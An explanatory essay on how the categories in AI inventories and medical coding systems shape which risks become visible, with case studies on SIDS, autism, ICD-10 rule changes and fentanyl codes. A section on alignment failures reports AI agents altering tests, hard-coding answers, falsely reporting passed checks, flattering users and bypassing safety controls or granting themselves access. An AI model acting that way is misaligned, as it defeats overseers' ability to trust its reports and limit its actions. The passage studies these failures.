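# How the categories used in AI inventories shape which risks become visible

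## What is an AI inventory, and what does it mean to lump or split systems?

An AI inventory is a list that an organisation keeps of the AI systems it builds or uses. When an authority keeps such a list for many organisations, it is usually called a register or registry. Each row is an entry, and the columns hold facts about it, such as its purpose, its supplier and the harm it could do. The choice of what counts as one entry affects which problems a reader can notice. A fault that appears in three places looks like one large problem if the three share an entry, and like three small ones if they do not. Medicine has had this difficulty for more than a century, because revisions of its disease codes have changed the statistics without any change in patients.

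Organisations keep inventories partly to manage their own risks. The AI risk playbook published by NIST, the US standards institute, describes an inventory as an organised database of information about a system or model, such as its documentation, links to its source code, incident response plans and the names of the people responsible. Staff can use it to quickly find out when a model was last updated, how many models are in service and how many users they affect. NIST prefers an inventory that covers every system, since a partial one may lose much of its value, but accepts one that covers at least high-risk systems and those used in high-stakes settings.

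US federal agencies are also legally required to keep an inventory. According to the trade publication FedScoop, an executive order began the practice in the final days of the first Trump administration, and Congress later made it law. The White House budget office (OMB) set out the current rules in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies send OMB their inventories once a year and post the releasable part on their websites. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says these public lists make agencies more accountable and show suppliers what the government needs. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive (2026). Because these figures count entries, the total would also rise if agencies reported more thoroughly or split old entries into smaller ones.

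An incident database contains reports of harms or failures involving AI, which its keepers sort into a fixed set of categories. Unlike an inventory, which lists systems because they exist, it includes a system only after something has gone wrong and somebody has reported it. To estimate how often a kind of system fails, an analyst needs the number of failures from the incident database and the number of systems from the inventory. The ratio means little unless both records divide systems up in the same way.

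### Four decisions

Anyone who compiles an inventory must decide what counts as one entry, what to leave out, which entries to merge and which labels to attach. The federal rules show all four decisions.

An entry in an AI inventory could be a use, a product, a model or an agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as sending emails or running programs). OMB counts use cases, meaning specific scenarios in which AI helps an agency carry out its mission, make decisions or provide the public with some benefit.

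Some AI systems do not appear in inventories because the rules exclude them. OMB exempts AI inside national security systems, AI in the intelligence community, and most basic and applied research. The Defense Department does not have to submit an inventory. Research loses its exemption if, for example, the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals. When an inventory has no entry of a certain kind, readers therefore cannot tell whether no such system exists or whether the rules exclude it.

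Merging preserves more information. OMB names twenty common uses of AI, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and generating code, that an agency may report once no matter how many offices have them. OMB allows this because it considers listing every instance impracticable now that so much commercial software includes AI. A reader can learn from a merged entry that the agency generates code with AI, but not how many teams do so or whether any of them works on something sensitive.

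Labels let readers sort and filter entries. Federal entries list a topic, a stage of development and whether the use is high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A high-impact use needs its own entry even if it would otherwise fall among the twenty common uses. Changing the labels makes it hard to compare one year with the next. FedScoop had this problem with the 2025 topics because the categories had changed slightly since 2024, when "mission enabling" was by far the largest group.

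Labels also depend on entries. If one entry covers two systems with different risks, a single label has to serve for both.

### Lumping, splitting and "other"

Lumping means recording things that differ in some respect under one entry or category, and splitting means recording things that share some feature under separate ones. Bowker and Star (1999) explain in *Sorting Things Out* that biologists call each other lumpers, who see fewer categories and more in common, or splitters, who will name a new species based on smaller differences. Neither habit is a mistake in itself. Every entry lumps something, because no two uses of a system are alike in all respects, and a list that split on every difference would be too long to read.

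Most schemes also have a residual category, called "other" or "not elsewhere classified", for whatever fits no named category. Its members may have nothing else in common. A new kind of failure may well be recorded there first, mixed in with unrelated cases, and readers can't detect it from the total for "other".

A hypothetical city housing office illustrates the effect of choosing what to list as an inventory entry. The office uses one language model, Model M, in two tools. The first is a chat assistant that clerks use to draft letters and a technical team uses to write code. The second is a purchased tool that screens housing applications.

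| Basis of the list | Entries | What a reader can find out | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Drafting letters; writing code; screening applications | Whether AI plays a part in decisions about applicants | That all three uses depend on one model |
| Product | Chat assistant; screening tool | Which supplier to call and which contract to suspend | That the assistant does two different jobs, and that both products share a model |
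| Model | Model M | Whether the office depends on a model with a known fault | Which jobs the fault could affect |

If a rejected applicant asks whether AI had anything to do with the decision, staff can answer from the list by use but not from the list by model. If the developer of Model M announces a fault in it, the list by model immediately shows that the office has the affected model, while the list by use shows three unrelated rows. The list by product is most useful if there is a security hole in the chat assistant.

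The choice of list also affects risk labels. On the list by use, the office can mark screening as high-impact without marking letter-writing. All the uses share one row on the list by model, so a high-impact label would bring letter-writing under rules meant for screening, and a low-risk label would hide the screening. Under the federal merging rule, letters and code could both go into the list of common uses, and only screening would keep a full entry. Adding a column for the model to the list by use would remove much of the difficulty, provided the office knows which model its supplier has built on.

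### Failures that matter for alignment

Some faults come from the model and can appear in every use of it. An alignment-relevant failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

The best documented kind is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the job that the score was supposed to measure. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, records cases in which models raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, current agents still often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, sometimes despite instructions not to.

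In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) define deception as a model misrepresenting its own actions, knowledge or intent. An example would be a coding agent that skips a safety check and then reports that the check passed.

Sycophancy means flattering users against their interest. In one of Chen and colleagues' test questions, someone proposes putting their entire savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the person's instinct. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a model endorses a patient's wrong self-diagnosis because the patient sounds confident.

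A system acts beyond its authority when it takes a risky step that nobody permitted, such as sending a letter that cancels a contract when a manager asked only for a draft. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a more serious form, in which an agent bypasses safety controls or gives itself access it should not have.

These failures differ from ordinary error and from misuse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define the categories that Google DeepMind uses. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on infrastructure. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system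 knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They define "knowingly" broadly enough to include even an instinctive bias left over from training. They also warn that the categories overlap and do not cover everything.

The outcome alone often does not show which of these has happened. In the invented housing office, the screening tool might reject an eligible family because it misread a scanned payslip, which is an error, or because a clerk set it to reject people from a certain district, which is misuse. Or training might have rewarded the tool for closing cases quickly, and rejecting a difficult case is the quickest way to close it. All three would leave the same rejected application in the file, but each needs a different fix.

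Preventing misalignment does not prevent misuse, since a system that faithfully follows its users will also follow malicious ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Misalignment, however, does not require a malicious user. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models in 35 simulated workplace scenarios where the assigned tasks were routine but the model encountered both a threat to its goals and an opportunity to act badly. Misalignment rates differed by up to 62 percentage points between models, with two of Google's Gemini models highest and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 near zero. Because the workplaces were simulated and another model judged the behavior, the exact rates may not carry over to real workplaces. Still, the size of the gap suggests that two agencies with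 identical inventory entries for "screening applications" could face quite different risks if they use different models.

Researchers also disagree on how to group these failures. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* classifies sycophancy as a subtype of reward hacking. Chen and colleagues treat the two as separate failure modes, so a count of reward hacking would include sycophancy under the first scheme but not the second. Their sixteen modes also include hallucination, the confident invention of false information, which Shah and colleagues would often call a mistake. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 lumps more heavily, placing both unreliable performance and possible loss of control under "malfunctions", according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A rising count of malfunctions could therefore mean more unreliable software or more systems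 escaping human control, and the count alone would not show which.

### Classification as infrastructure

Disagreement of this kind is normal, according to Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out*, a standard work on classification. They define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people sort things to get some kind of work done. Ideally, the boxes would follow one consistent principle, not overlap, and cover everything. They report that no working system they examined met these requirements, and they doubt that any could.

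Their central claim is that classifications are infrastructure, like plumbing or the electricity grid. People build categories into forms, software and office routines, and then stop noticing them. "The easier they are to use, the harder they are to see," they write of such systems. The arguments that produced the categories are archived, if they were recorded at all, and later users mistake the categories for a plain description of the world. In an earlier paper, *How things (actor-net)work*, Bowker and Star (1996) described making categories as a political process in which the makers decide what will be visible within the system and therefore what will not.

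So a classification favours somebody. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another," they write in the book. They consider this unavoidable and dangerous, though not bad in itself. In one of their cases, a health insurer was setting its payment codes. Doctors wanted very fine categories so they could charge for each procedure separately, while administrators and data-entry staff wanted coarse ones that were quicker to handle. Outsiders received only the forms and the codebook, with no sign of the dispute.

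Lumping can hide the work of a whole occupation, as it did with nursing. Hospitals usually billed nurses' work as part of the price of the room, and medical records omitted much of it. In response, researchers in Iowa split this work into 336 named interventions, from giving pain relief to helping a patient cough. This made the work visible, but it also made nurses easier to monitor and could allow managers to give some of their tasks to lower-paid staff. Bowker and Star therefore do not recommend making everything visible. The same caution applies to AI inventories, because more detailed entries create more work for the offices that file them and expose those offices to more scrutiny.

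In the book, Bowker and Star pay special attention to what ends up in "other". They urge designers to keep examining what their categories obscure, because new knowledge may come from there. They cite a precaution in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the worldwide system for coding illnesses and causes of death. The ICD uses "not elsewhere classified" throughout but never as a top-level category, which spreads out the uncertain cases and keeps them close to the conditions they most resemble. An inventory with a single top-level "other" category separates uncertain cases from the ones they most resemble.

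Categories can also conceal disagreement among the people who apply them. Bowker and Star imagine two clerks entering data into a medical database, one of whom regards abortion as a medical procedure and the other as a crime. The first records abortions and the second leaves them out, and an analyst who later adds up the totals can't know that the clerks differed. Two agencies that understand "high-impact" differently would create the same problem in a federal total.

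The book's evidence consists of detailed histories, including those of tuberculosis wards and of race classification under apartheid. These histories show that categories can hide things and how this happens, but they do little to measure the size of the effect. Some of the causes are mundane. Bowker and Star found that the original ICD had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the census sheets of the time.

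## How have revisions of medical codes created and erased conditions?

The International Classification of Diseases has grown from about 200 diseases to about 8,000 categories in its tenth revision, ICD-10. Coders use it to turn the causes doctors write on death certificates into codes that statisticians can count. New revisions have appeared every ten to twenty years since 1900 to keep up with changes in medicine. The US used ICD-9 for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and has used ICD-10 since 1999, according to *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001), a report from the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which compiles the country's death statistics. American psychiatrists have their own manual, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association first published in 1952.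 Recent editions list the symptoms a patient must have for each diagnosis.

Revisions of the two manuals have added, widened and deleted categories, and changed the rules for choosing between them.

### A new category: sudden infant death syndrome

Some babies die suddenly in their sleep and no cause can be found. Before 1969 doctors had no agreed name for these deaths, and seem to have recorded many as respiratory infections, accidental suffocation or ill-defined causes. That year an international conference adopted the term sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) for an unexpected death that a thorough post-mortem investigation fails to explain. The term was meant to let researchers study these deaths as a distinct group, according to Goldstein, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Inconsistent classification of unexplained sudden deaths in infants and children hinders surveillance*.

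Müller-Nordhorn, Hettler-Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Association between sudden infant death syndrome and diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis immunisation*, found that recorded US deaths from SIDS per birth rose by about 27% a year from 1968 to 1971 and by 47% a year from 1971 to 1974, more than a sixfold rise in six years. Growth then dropped to 3% a year.

Müller-Nordhorn and colleagues conclude that the early rise in SIDS most likely came from coding. To check, they combined the rate for SIDS with the rates for the categories in which those deaths had probably been recorded before (ill-defined causes, suffocation and respiratory disease). The combined rate fell throughout the 1970s. The check is rough because deaths from respiratory disease may have been falling for other reasons, which could have offset a real rise in SIDS. Without respiratory disease, the combined rate rose by about 8%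 a year from 1970 to 1975. The researchers were mainly interested in whether vaccination affects SIDS, and they left the years before 1975 out of that analysis because they did not trust the trend.

The new category nevertheless helped researchers find causes. With the deaths grouped under one name, researchers could see that they were connected with sleep and that most occurred between two and six months of age, with few in newborns. Further studies found that babies who slept face down were at higher risk. Campaigns in the early 1990s told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, and the US rate fell by about 8% a year from 1991 to 2001.

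Part of this fall in sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) also came from coding, because certifiers had begun to record some of these deaths under other causes. Gilbert, Fell and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada*, cite US figures showing that SIDS fell by 16.6 deaths per 100,000 births between 1995–98 and 1999–2001, while deaths from suffocation and from ill-defined causes rose by 10.3. If that rise was entirely due to relabelling, relabelling explains about 60% of the fall.

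Canada had a similar fall in SIDS with little relabelling. Gilbert and colleagues found that the rate dropped from 78.4 to 34.6 deaths per 100,000 births between 1991–95 and 2001–05, while deaths from ill-defined causes and from suffocation in bed stayed level. Their data exclude Ontario, which has more than a third of Canadian births. Still, the comparison shows that a falling count can mostly reflect fewer deaths in one country and new labels in another.

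According to Goldstein and colleagues, certifiers moved away from SIDS partly because pathologists disagree about how much evidence they need before calling a death unexplained, and in many places they refuse to use the term SIDS at all. Coding rules also affect how deaths are counted. If a certificate reads "undetermined" but mentions possible asphyxia from sharing a bed, WHO's rules code the death as accidental suffocation in bed, which turns a risk factor into the cause. Another pathologist could certify an identical death as SIDS. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that more than half of the US deaths that would once have been counted as SIDS now appear under other headings.

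Researchers have responded by counting SIDS, unknown cause, and accidental suffocation or strangulation in bed together, as in *Rates of Sudden Unexpected Infant Death Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Guare, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Shifts between these codes should affect the combined total less than the count for any one code.

| US infant deaths, from Guare and colleagues | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
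|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDS (code R95) | 1,334 | 1,248 | 1,389 | 1,459 |
| Unknown cause (R99) | 1,385 | 1,263 | 1,164 | 1,315 |
| Suffocation or strangulation in bed (W75) | 852 | 982 | 929 | 988 |
| All three | 3,571 | 3,493 | 3,482 | 3,762 |

SIDS deaths rose by 11% in 2020, but the total hardly changed, which suggests that certifiers had mostly changed labels. In 2021 all three rows rose. Relabelling among the three codes cannot explain that, and Guare and colleagues suggest that the return of other respiratory infections after the first year of the pandemic may have contributed. A campaign about safe bedding would need to know whether more babies are suffocating, which the total cannot show.

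### A wider category: autism in California

The number of clients with autism at California's Department of Developmental Services rose by 634% between 1987 and 2003. Over roughly the same period, the criteria and procedures for diagnosing autism changed several times. A new edition of the DSM appeared in 1994 and a revised text in 2000, and California introduced new diagnostic guidance in 1998, 2001 and 2002.

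In *Diagnostic change and the increased prevalence of autism*, King and Bearman (2009) followed 7,003 clients through the department's records to find out how much these changes mattered. These were all the clients with an autism diagnosis who were born before 1987 and had records between 1992 and 2005. They were old enough in 1994 that anyone who met the earlier criteria should already have had the diagnosis. Yet 631 of them had entered the system diagnosed only with mental retardation, the term then used for intellectual disability, and were diagnosed with autism later.

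Clients were more likely to gain these new diagnoses in years when the criteria or procedures changed. In the five years with a change, the odds that a client would gain an autism diagnosis were between 1.55 and 1.82 times those in 2005, the comparison year. In 1995 and 1996, when nothing changed, the odds were about the same as in 2005. King and Bearman controlled for each client's social behavior and language skills, so changes in the clients themselves are unlikely to explain the pattern.

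They could not make the same comparison for younger people. A child born in 1995 might enter the system with an autism diagnosis straight away, and no record would show what the old criteria would have given. King and Bearman therefore applied the pattern from the older group to the whole caseload, with a calculation that in simplified form is:

Extra autism cases = sum over all years *t* of 0.08 × *M*ₜ × (*p*ₜ − *b*ₜ)

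Here *M*ₜ is the number of people with a diagnosis of mental retardation but not autism in year *t*. The factor 0.08 is the share of people with mental retardation who also had an autism diagnosis after all the changes, so it stands for the share whom the newer practices would eventually identify. The term *p*ₜ is the probability that such a person gains an autism diagnosis in year *t*, and *b*ₜ is what that probability would have been without that year's effect.

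This one path accounted for an estimated 26.4% of the increase in the autism caseload between 1992 and 2005 (95% confidence interval 16.25% to 36.48%). The estimate depends heavily on the 8% figure. Using 5% instead gives 16.9%, and using 10% gives 33.8%.

King and Bearman also distinguished diagnostic substitution, in which a new diagnosis replaces the old one, from diagnostic accretion, in which a person keeps the old diagnosis and gains another. Of the changes they studied, 95% were accretions and 5% were substitutions.

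Accretion, in which clinicians add a second label and keep the first, is hard to detect from totals because the first count does not fall as it would if the second label replaced it. In California, the number of people with a diagnosis of mental retardation grew from 90,422 to 139,080 between 1992 and 2005, while the number with autism grew from 4,446 to 28,046. The evidence of accretion was the rise in the number of people with both diagnoses, from 3,210 to 10,410, which someone comparing only the totals could easily miss.

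Earlier researchers had compared totals and reached different conclusions about diagnostic substitution. Croen and colleagues first attributed much of California's increase in autism to it, then withdrew the claim after Blaxill and colleagues criticised their analysis. Shattuck (2006), in *The contribution of diagnostic substitution to the growing administrative prevalence of autism*, studied children aged 6 to 11 in special education across the US. Between 1994 and 2003 the rate of autism rose from 0.6 to 3.1 per 1,000 children, while mental retardation fell by 2.8 per 1,000 and learning disabilities by 8.3. California was one of a few states that did not clearly follow this pattern.

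Record-keeping may explain some of the difference. King and Bearman point out that special education systems often allow only one diagnosis per child, so a school that adds autism has to remove another diagnosis. The developmental services department lets clients keep several. The same decision by a clinician would look like a replaced diagnosis in the school's records and an added one in the department's. Shattuck's totals also cannot show whether the same children moved from the older categories to autism. The two older categories together fell by about 11 per 1,000, more than four times the rise in autism, so most of that fall must have another explanation.

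Researchers still disagreed in 2009 about how much of the rise in autism came from changes in diagnosis. Hertz-Picciotto and Delwiche had estimated that changes in criteria might account for up to a third of the increase in California. King and Bearman estimated that diagnostic change accounted for a quarter, but said this might be too high for other places, partly because California re-examined clients often and had additional guidance. However, their estimate covers only people who would once have been diagnosed with mental retardation, and others may have come from different groups. In a study by Bishop and colleagues, 12 of 38 adults with a history of developmental language disorder met later criteria for autism or a milder related condition.

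The researchers also disagree about what explains the rest of the increase. King and Bearman left three quarters of it unexplained and thought environmental or genetic factors surely played an important role. Shattuck saw no support for an autism epidemic in the school data. Most states still recorded far fewer autistic children than population studies had found, which suggests that schools were catching up with children they had missed. King and Bearman's 26.4% should therefore not be read as the total effect of diagnostic changes.

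### A changed rule: pneumonia and Alzheimer's disease

A death certificate can name several conditions, but the main statistics count only the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. On the US form, doctors write this chain in Part I, from the immediate cause back to the origin, and list other contributing conditions in Part II. Coders normally choose the condition on the lowest completed line of Part I. Doctors often fill in the form incorrectly, so the ICD also has rules for choosing a different condition.

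Under Rule 3, if the condition a coder has chosen is obviously a direct result of another condition on the certificate, the coder must choose that other condition instead. Both ICD-9 and ICD-10 have this rule, but ICD-10 applies it to pneumonia much more widely.

Suppose an elderly woman has a bad fall and dies of pneumonia two months later. Her doctor writes pneumonia in Part I of the death certificate and the injury in Part II. An ICD-9 coder would choose pneumonia as the underlying cause of death, because an injury could replace it only if the injury had happened less than four weeks before death. An ICD-10 coder would choose the accident.

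Anderson and colleagues coded the same deaths under ICD-9 and ICD-10 and found 30% fewer deaths from pneumonia under ICD-10. The deaths no longer counted as pneumonia were assigned to heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and several other categories.

By contrast, coders attributed 55% more deaths to Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10 than under ICD-9, but Rule 3 explains little of the increase. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, so if a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", the coder had to record presenile dementia, which had a separate code. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's counts as Alzheimer's disease. About 95% of the additional deaths had been coded as presenile dementia under ICD-9.

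Recoding also changed the ranking of causes of death. Alzheimer's disease was not among the ten leading causes of death in 1996 under ICD-9, but it ranked eighth when the same deaths were recoded under ICD-10. Chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten. California Healthline's *'Few Surprises' in New CDC Report on Death Rates* reported that Alzheimer's had risen from twelfth place to eighth in a year in the official figures for 1999, ahead of car accidents and breast cancer. The article mentioned the new classification, but a reader who saw only the ranking could have mistaken the change for a sudden rise in the disease.

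### Bridge coding and the comparability ratio

Bridge coding means coding the same records under both the old and the new scheme, so any difference between the two counts must come from the change of scheme. Anderson and colleagues bridge-coded 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths of US residents in 1996. Software could not handle about a fifth of the certificates, and staff had coded only a few of these by hand in time for the first report, so some causes had too few records for a reliable result.

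For each cause, they calculated a comparability ratio:

Comparability ratio = deaths from the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths from the cause under ICD-9

A comparability ratio below 1 means the new scheme assigns fewer deaths to a cause than the old one, and a ratio above 1 means it assigns more. The preliminary ratio was 0.6982 for influenza and pneumonia together and 1.5536 for Alzheimer's disease. The final ratios are 0.6974 and 1.5812, according to *Comparability ratio*, a reference page from the CDC, the US public health agency. The same calculation would work for other labels, including the risk labels on AI systems, if somebody applied both schemes to the same records.

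Statisticians can multiply an old count by the ratio to estimate what the new scheme would have produced. The US recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998, the last year of ICD-9. Multiplying that count by the ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, which statisticians can compare with the preliminary count for 1999.

| Deaths from influenza and pneumonia, from Anderson and colleagues | 1998 | 1999 | Change |
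|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 91,871 | 63,686 | −30.7% |
| With 1998 converted to ICD-10 | 64,144 | 63,686 | −0.7% |

Almost the whole fall in these recorded deaths came from the new rule. Without the conversion, it looks as though nearly a third of them had been prevented in one year.

The conversion is less certain for Alzheimer's disease. Recorded deaths nearly doubled, from 22,725 in 1998 to 44,536 in 1999. Applying the final ratio of 1.5812 reduces the increase to about 24%. But Anderson and colleagues warned that a ratio based on 1996 deaths would be too low for later years, because doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" increasingly often. They estimated that the ratio for 1998 was at least 1.69, which would reduce the increase to 16% or less. A ratio can therefore become outdated within two years if doctors change what they write on death certificates.

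A ratio of 1 means that as many deaths moved into a category as moved out, so it does not prove that a revision left the category alone. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, yet deaths had moved in both directions. Some deaths moved to cancer from pneumonia, where ICD-9 coders had assigned them. Others moved from cancer to HIV, because ICD-10 accepts HIV as the origin of any cancer, while ICD-9 accepted it for only a few kinds. Readers need a table showing where each old category's deaths went, as well as the ratio, to see such movements.

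The ratio for a whole population may also be wrong for part of it. CDC cautions against applying its ratios to particular ages, races or sexes, because causes of death differ among these groups. A country also cannot safely use another country's ratios. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* (Rey, Aouba and colleagues, 2011) lists ratios for stroke and related diseases of 0.97 in France, 1.03 in Sweden and 1.13 in England and Wales for the same change from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

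Rey and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, most European countries have not used bridge coding to assess changes in the ICD. They developed a cheaper method for such cases, in which a program searches yearly death rates for sudden jumps. They tried it on 13 causes of death in six countries from 1970 onwards and found 49 jumps. The national statistics offices responded about 44 of these and confirmed that 42 came from changes in how they produced the data. In Sweden, recorded deaths from rheumatic heart disease fell by 92% in 1982 after a coding change, then multiplied by 15 in 1987, when the country adopted ICD-9.

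The method missed some smaller changes, such as one that raised recorded Swedish deaths from Hodgkin's disease by 13%. It also looks only for sudden changes, so it would be poorly suited to detecting the gradual drift away from SIDS as one pathologist after another stopped using the term.

### A broad category: fentanyl

Sometimes the categories stay the same while the causes of death change. ICD-10 code T40.4 covers poisoning by synthetic opioids other than methadone. It includes fentanyl, a very strong painkiller that people now often buy illegally, and tramadol, a much weaker one that doctors prescribe. A rise in deaths coded T40.4 shows that more deaths involve synthetic opioids, but not which ones. The difference matters because changes to prescribing might reduce deaths from tramadol but would do little about illegal fentanyl.

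Most federal updates on overdose deaths did not give a separate figure for fentanyl, according to Filter's *CDC Identifies Specific Drugs Most Frequently Cited in Overdose Deaths*. Readers had to assume that fentanyl accounted for most of the deaths coded T40.4.

The death certificates often named the drug, so NCHS developed a program that searches the certifier's own words instead of the codes, in both parts of the certificate and in the description of how the injury happened. Pharmacy Times' *report details top 10 drugs involved in overdoses* said the search showed that the drug most often involved in overdose deaths had changed from oxycodone in 2011 to fentanyl in 2016. Oxycodone and fentanyl fall under different codes, so the codes could show deaths shifting from one group of opioids to another, but not that fentanyl was responsible.

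To improve monitoring of the opioid epidemic, the US split the category on October 1, 2020, but only in the version of ICD-10 that hospitals and clinics use for patients. AHA Coding Clinic's *Synthetic Narcotics* (2020), the American Hospital Association's guidance for coders, lists the new groups as T40.41 for fentanyl and similar drugs, T40.42 for tramadol and T40.49 for other synthetic narcotics. The split produced 54 codes because each group is subdivided by how the drug caused harm, including as a side effect, and by stage of treatment. *DOR Notification 2021 DOR ICD 10 CM Code Update* (2020), a Tennessee Department of Health notice to hospitals that report overdoses, explained that the change would allow more specific reporting of overdoses from synthetic opioids.

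By then fentanyl had been the leading overdose drug for at least four years. Death statistics, which use the international version of ICD-10, still depend on the text search to identify individual drugs. NCHS (2026) used it for a report on deaths from 2017 to 2023, citing the limitations of the codes. In the CDC summary *Most Common Drugs in U.S. Overdose Deaths*, Tsai (2026) describes the results as more detailed than the agency's regular monthly and annual figures.

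The search can find a drug only if the certifier named it, but it allowed NCHS to count fentanyl deaths from years when no code for them existed. This was possible only because the records kept the original wording alongside the codes.

### A deleted category: homosexuality

When a diagnostic manual drops a category, the number of people recorded under it falls to zero, whether or not they had anything wrong with them. The DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder from its first edition in 1952. In December 1973 the board of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove it. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, and in 1974 about 58% of those who voted upheld the decision.

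Those who wanted to keep the diagnosis, many of them psychoanalysts, believed that homosexuality resulted from disturbed development in childhood. They also accused the association, which decided the question by vote, of giving in to political pressure from gay activists, who had been disrupting its meetings since 1970.

Good evidence supported removing homosexuality as a diagnosis, however. Psychiatrists had based much of their view on gay people in treatment, who were likely to be unhappy or ill. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men who were not in treatment. She gave them standard personality tests and asked experts to judge the results without knowing which men were gay. The experts rated the two groups as equally well adjusted and could not reliably pick out the gay men. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued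 that a mental disorder should regularly cause distress or interfere with a person's life, and that homosexuality often did neither.

The category disappeared in stages. The association replaced it with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people whose orientation distressed them. The 1980 edition had a similar diagnosis, "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which the association removed in 1987. Homosexuality itself remained in the ICD until WHO's member states approved ICD-10 in 1990.

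Removing homosexuality as a psychiatric diagnosis in 1973 did not hide a disease. When certifiers stopped using SIDS, babies were still dying and their deaths still had to be counted. A gay man with depression, by contrast, could still be diagnosed with depression after 1973. The old label may even have made his illness harder to notice, if his doctor attributed his unhappiness to homosexuality and looked no further.

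Bridge coding could not have settled whether to remove homosexuality as a diagnosis, because any deleted category has a comparability ratio of 0, even if it describes a real disease. Psychiatrists needed evidence from outside their own records, such as Hooker's study of men who had never been their patients.

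## When does grouping make a failure easier or harder to detect?

Deaths from fentanyl were hard to spot in the US statistics because they shared a code with deaths from a much weaker drug. Very narrow categories can also hide a rise, because each may contain too few cases to distinguish it from chance. Whether an analyst should merge or split categories depends mainly on how many members of a group share the fault and whether the groups match its cause.

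### Dilution and chance

Suppose that a share *p* of a group of AI systems fails at a rate *r*₁, and the rest fail at the normal rate *r*₀. The failure rate of the whole group is:

Group rate = *r*₀ + *p*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

If only a small share of the systems in a group is affected, the group's failure rate stays close to normal even when those systems fail often. For example, if 5% of the systems fail at a rate of 10% and the others at 1%, the group's rate is 1% + 0.05 × 9%, or 1.45%.

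An analyst then has to decide whether 1.45% is a real rise or bad luck. If failures are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. Counts typically differ from the average by about its square root, so a group that averages 100 failures a month will often have 90 or 110, and a group that averages one will often have none or two.

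In a group of *n* systems, the normal number of failures is *nr*₀, and the fault adds *np*(*r*₁ − *r*₀). Dividing the extra failures by the typical chance variation gives a rough measure of how clearly the fault stands out:

Signal = *np*(*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ √(*nr*₀)

A signal of 1 is no larger than ordinary variation, while chance rarely produces a signal of 5 or 6. Adding unaffected systems to the group increases the chance variation but not the number of extra failures, so the signal weakens. If the added systems all have the fault, the extra failures grow in proportion to group size but the chance variation grows only as its square root, so the signal strengthens. Many real cases fall between these two. Merging two groups of equal size strengthens the signal only if the second group has at least 41% as many extra failures as the first.

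### A fault among 1,000 deployments

A hypothetical government has 1,000 AI deployments, meaning separate installations of a system. Normally 1% of them fail in a month, so officials expect about 10 failures. Then a supplier releases a new version of one model, and the monthly failure rate rises to 10% among the 50 deployments that run it.

If officials count all failures together, the fault raises the expected total from 10 a month to about 14.5. Without the fault, 15 or more failures would still occur by chance in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year, so officials would have little reason to investigate a count of 15.

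If an inventory lists deployments by model version, the 50 faulty ones share an entry. The fault raises that entry's average from 0.5 failures a month to 5. At the normal rate, five or more failures would occur in only about 0.02% of months, so an official who saw five could be fairly sure that something was wrong with that version.

Splitting makes a fault harder to detect when it affects every deployment. Suppose instead that a change to a shared component triples every deployment's failure rate to 3%. The pooled count would be about 30, and at the old rate a count that high would occur by chance about once in four million months. But if officials split the deployments into 20 entries of 50, each entry would average 1.5 failures. If they investigate any entry with at least five failures, there is about a 31% chance that at least one entry will reach five in a given month.

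Detection also depends on what officials sort by. Suppose only the new model version is faulty, but officials list deployments by use, and each of 20 uses has two or three of the 50 faulty deployments. Each entry then averages 0.725 failures instead of 0.5, and the chance that at least one entry reaches five is about 2%. Officials would almost certainly miss the fault, even though this list has the same number of entries as the list by version and the entries are the same size.

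The table below shows the chance of an alarm in any one month. The alarm goes off at five failures for an entry of 50 deployments and at 20 for the pooled list, because these thresholds make false alarms equally rare.

| What goes wrong | One pooled entry | 20 entries by model version | 20 entries by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One version fails at 10% | 10% | 56% | 2% |
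| Every deployment fails at 3% | 98% | 31% | 31% |

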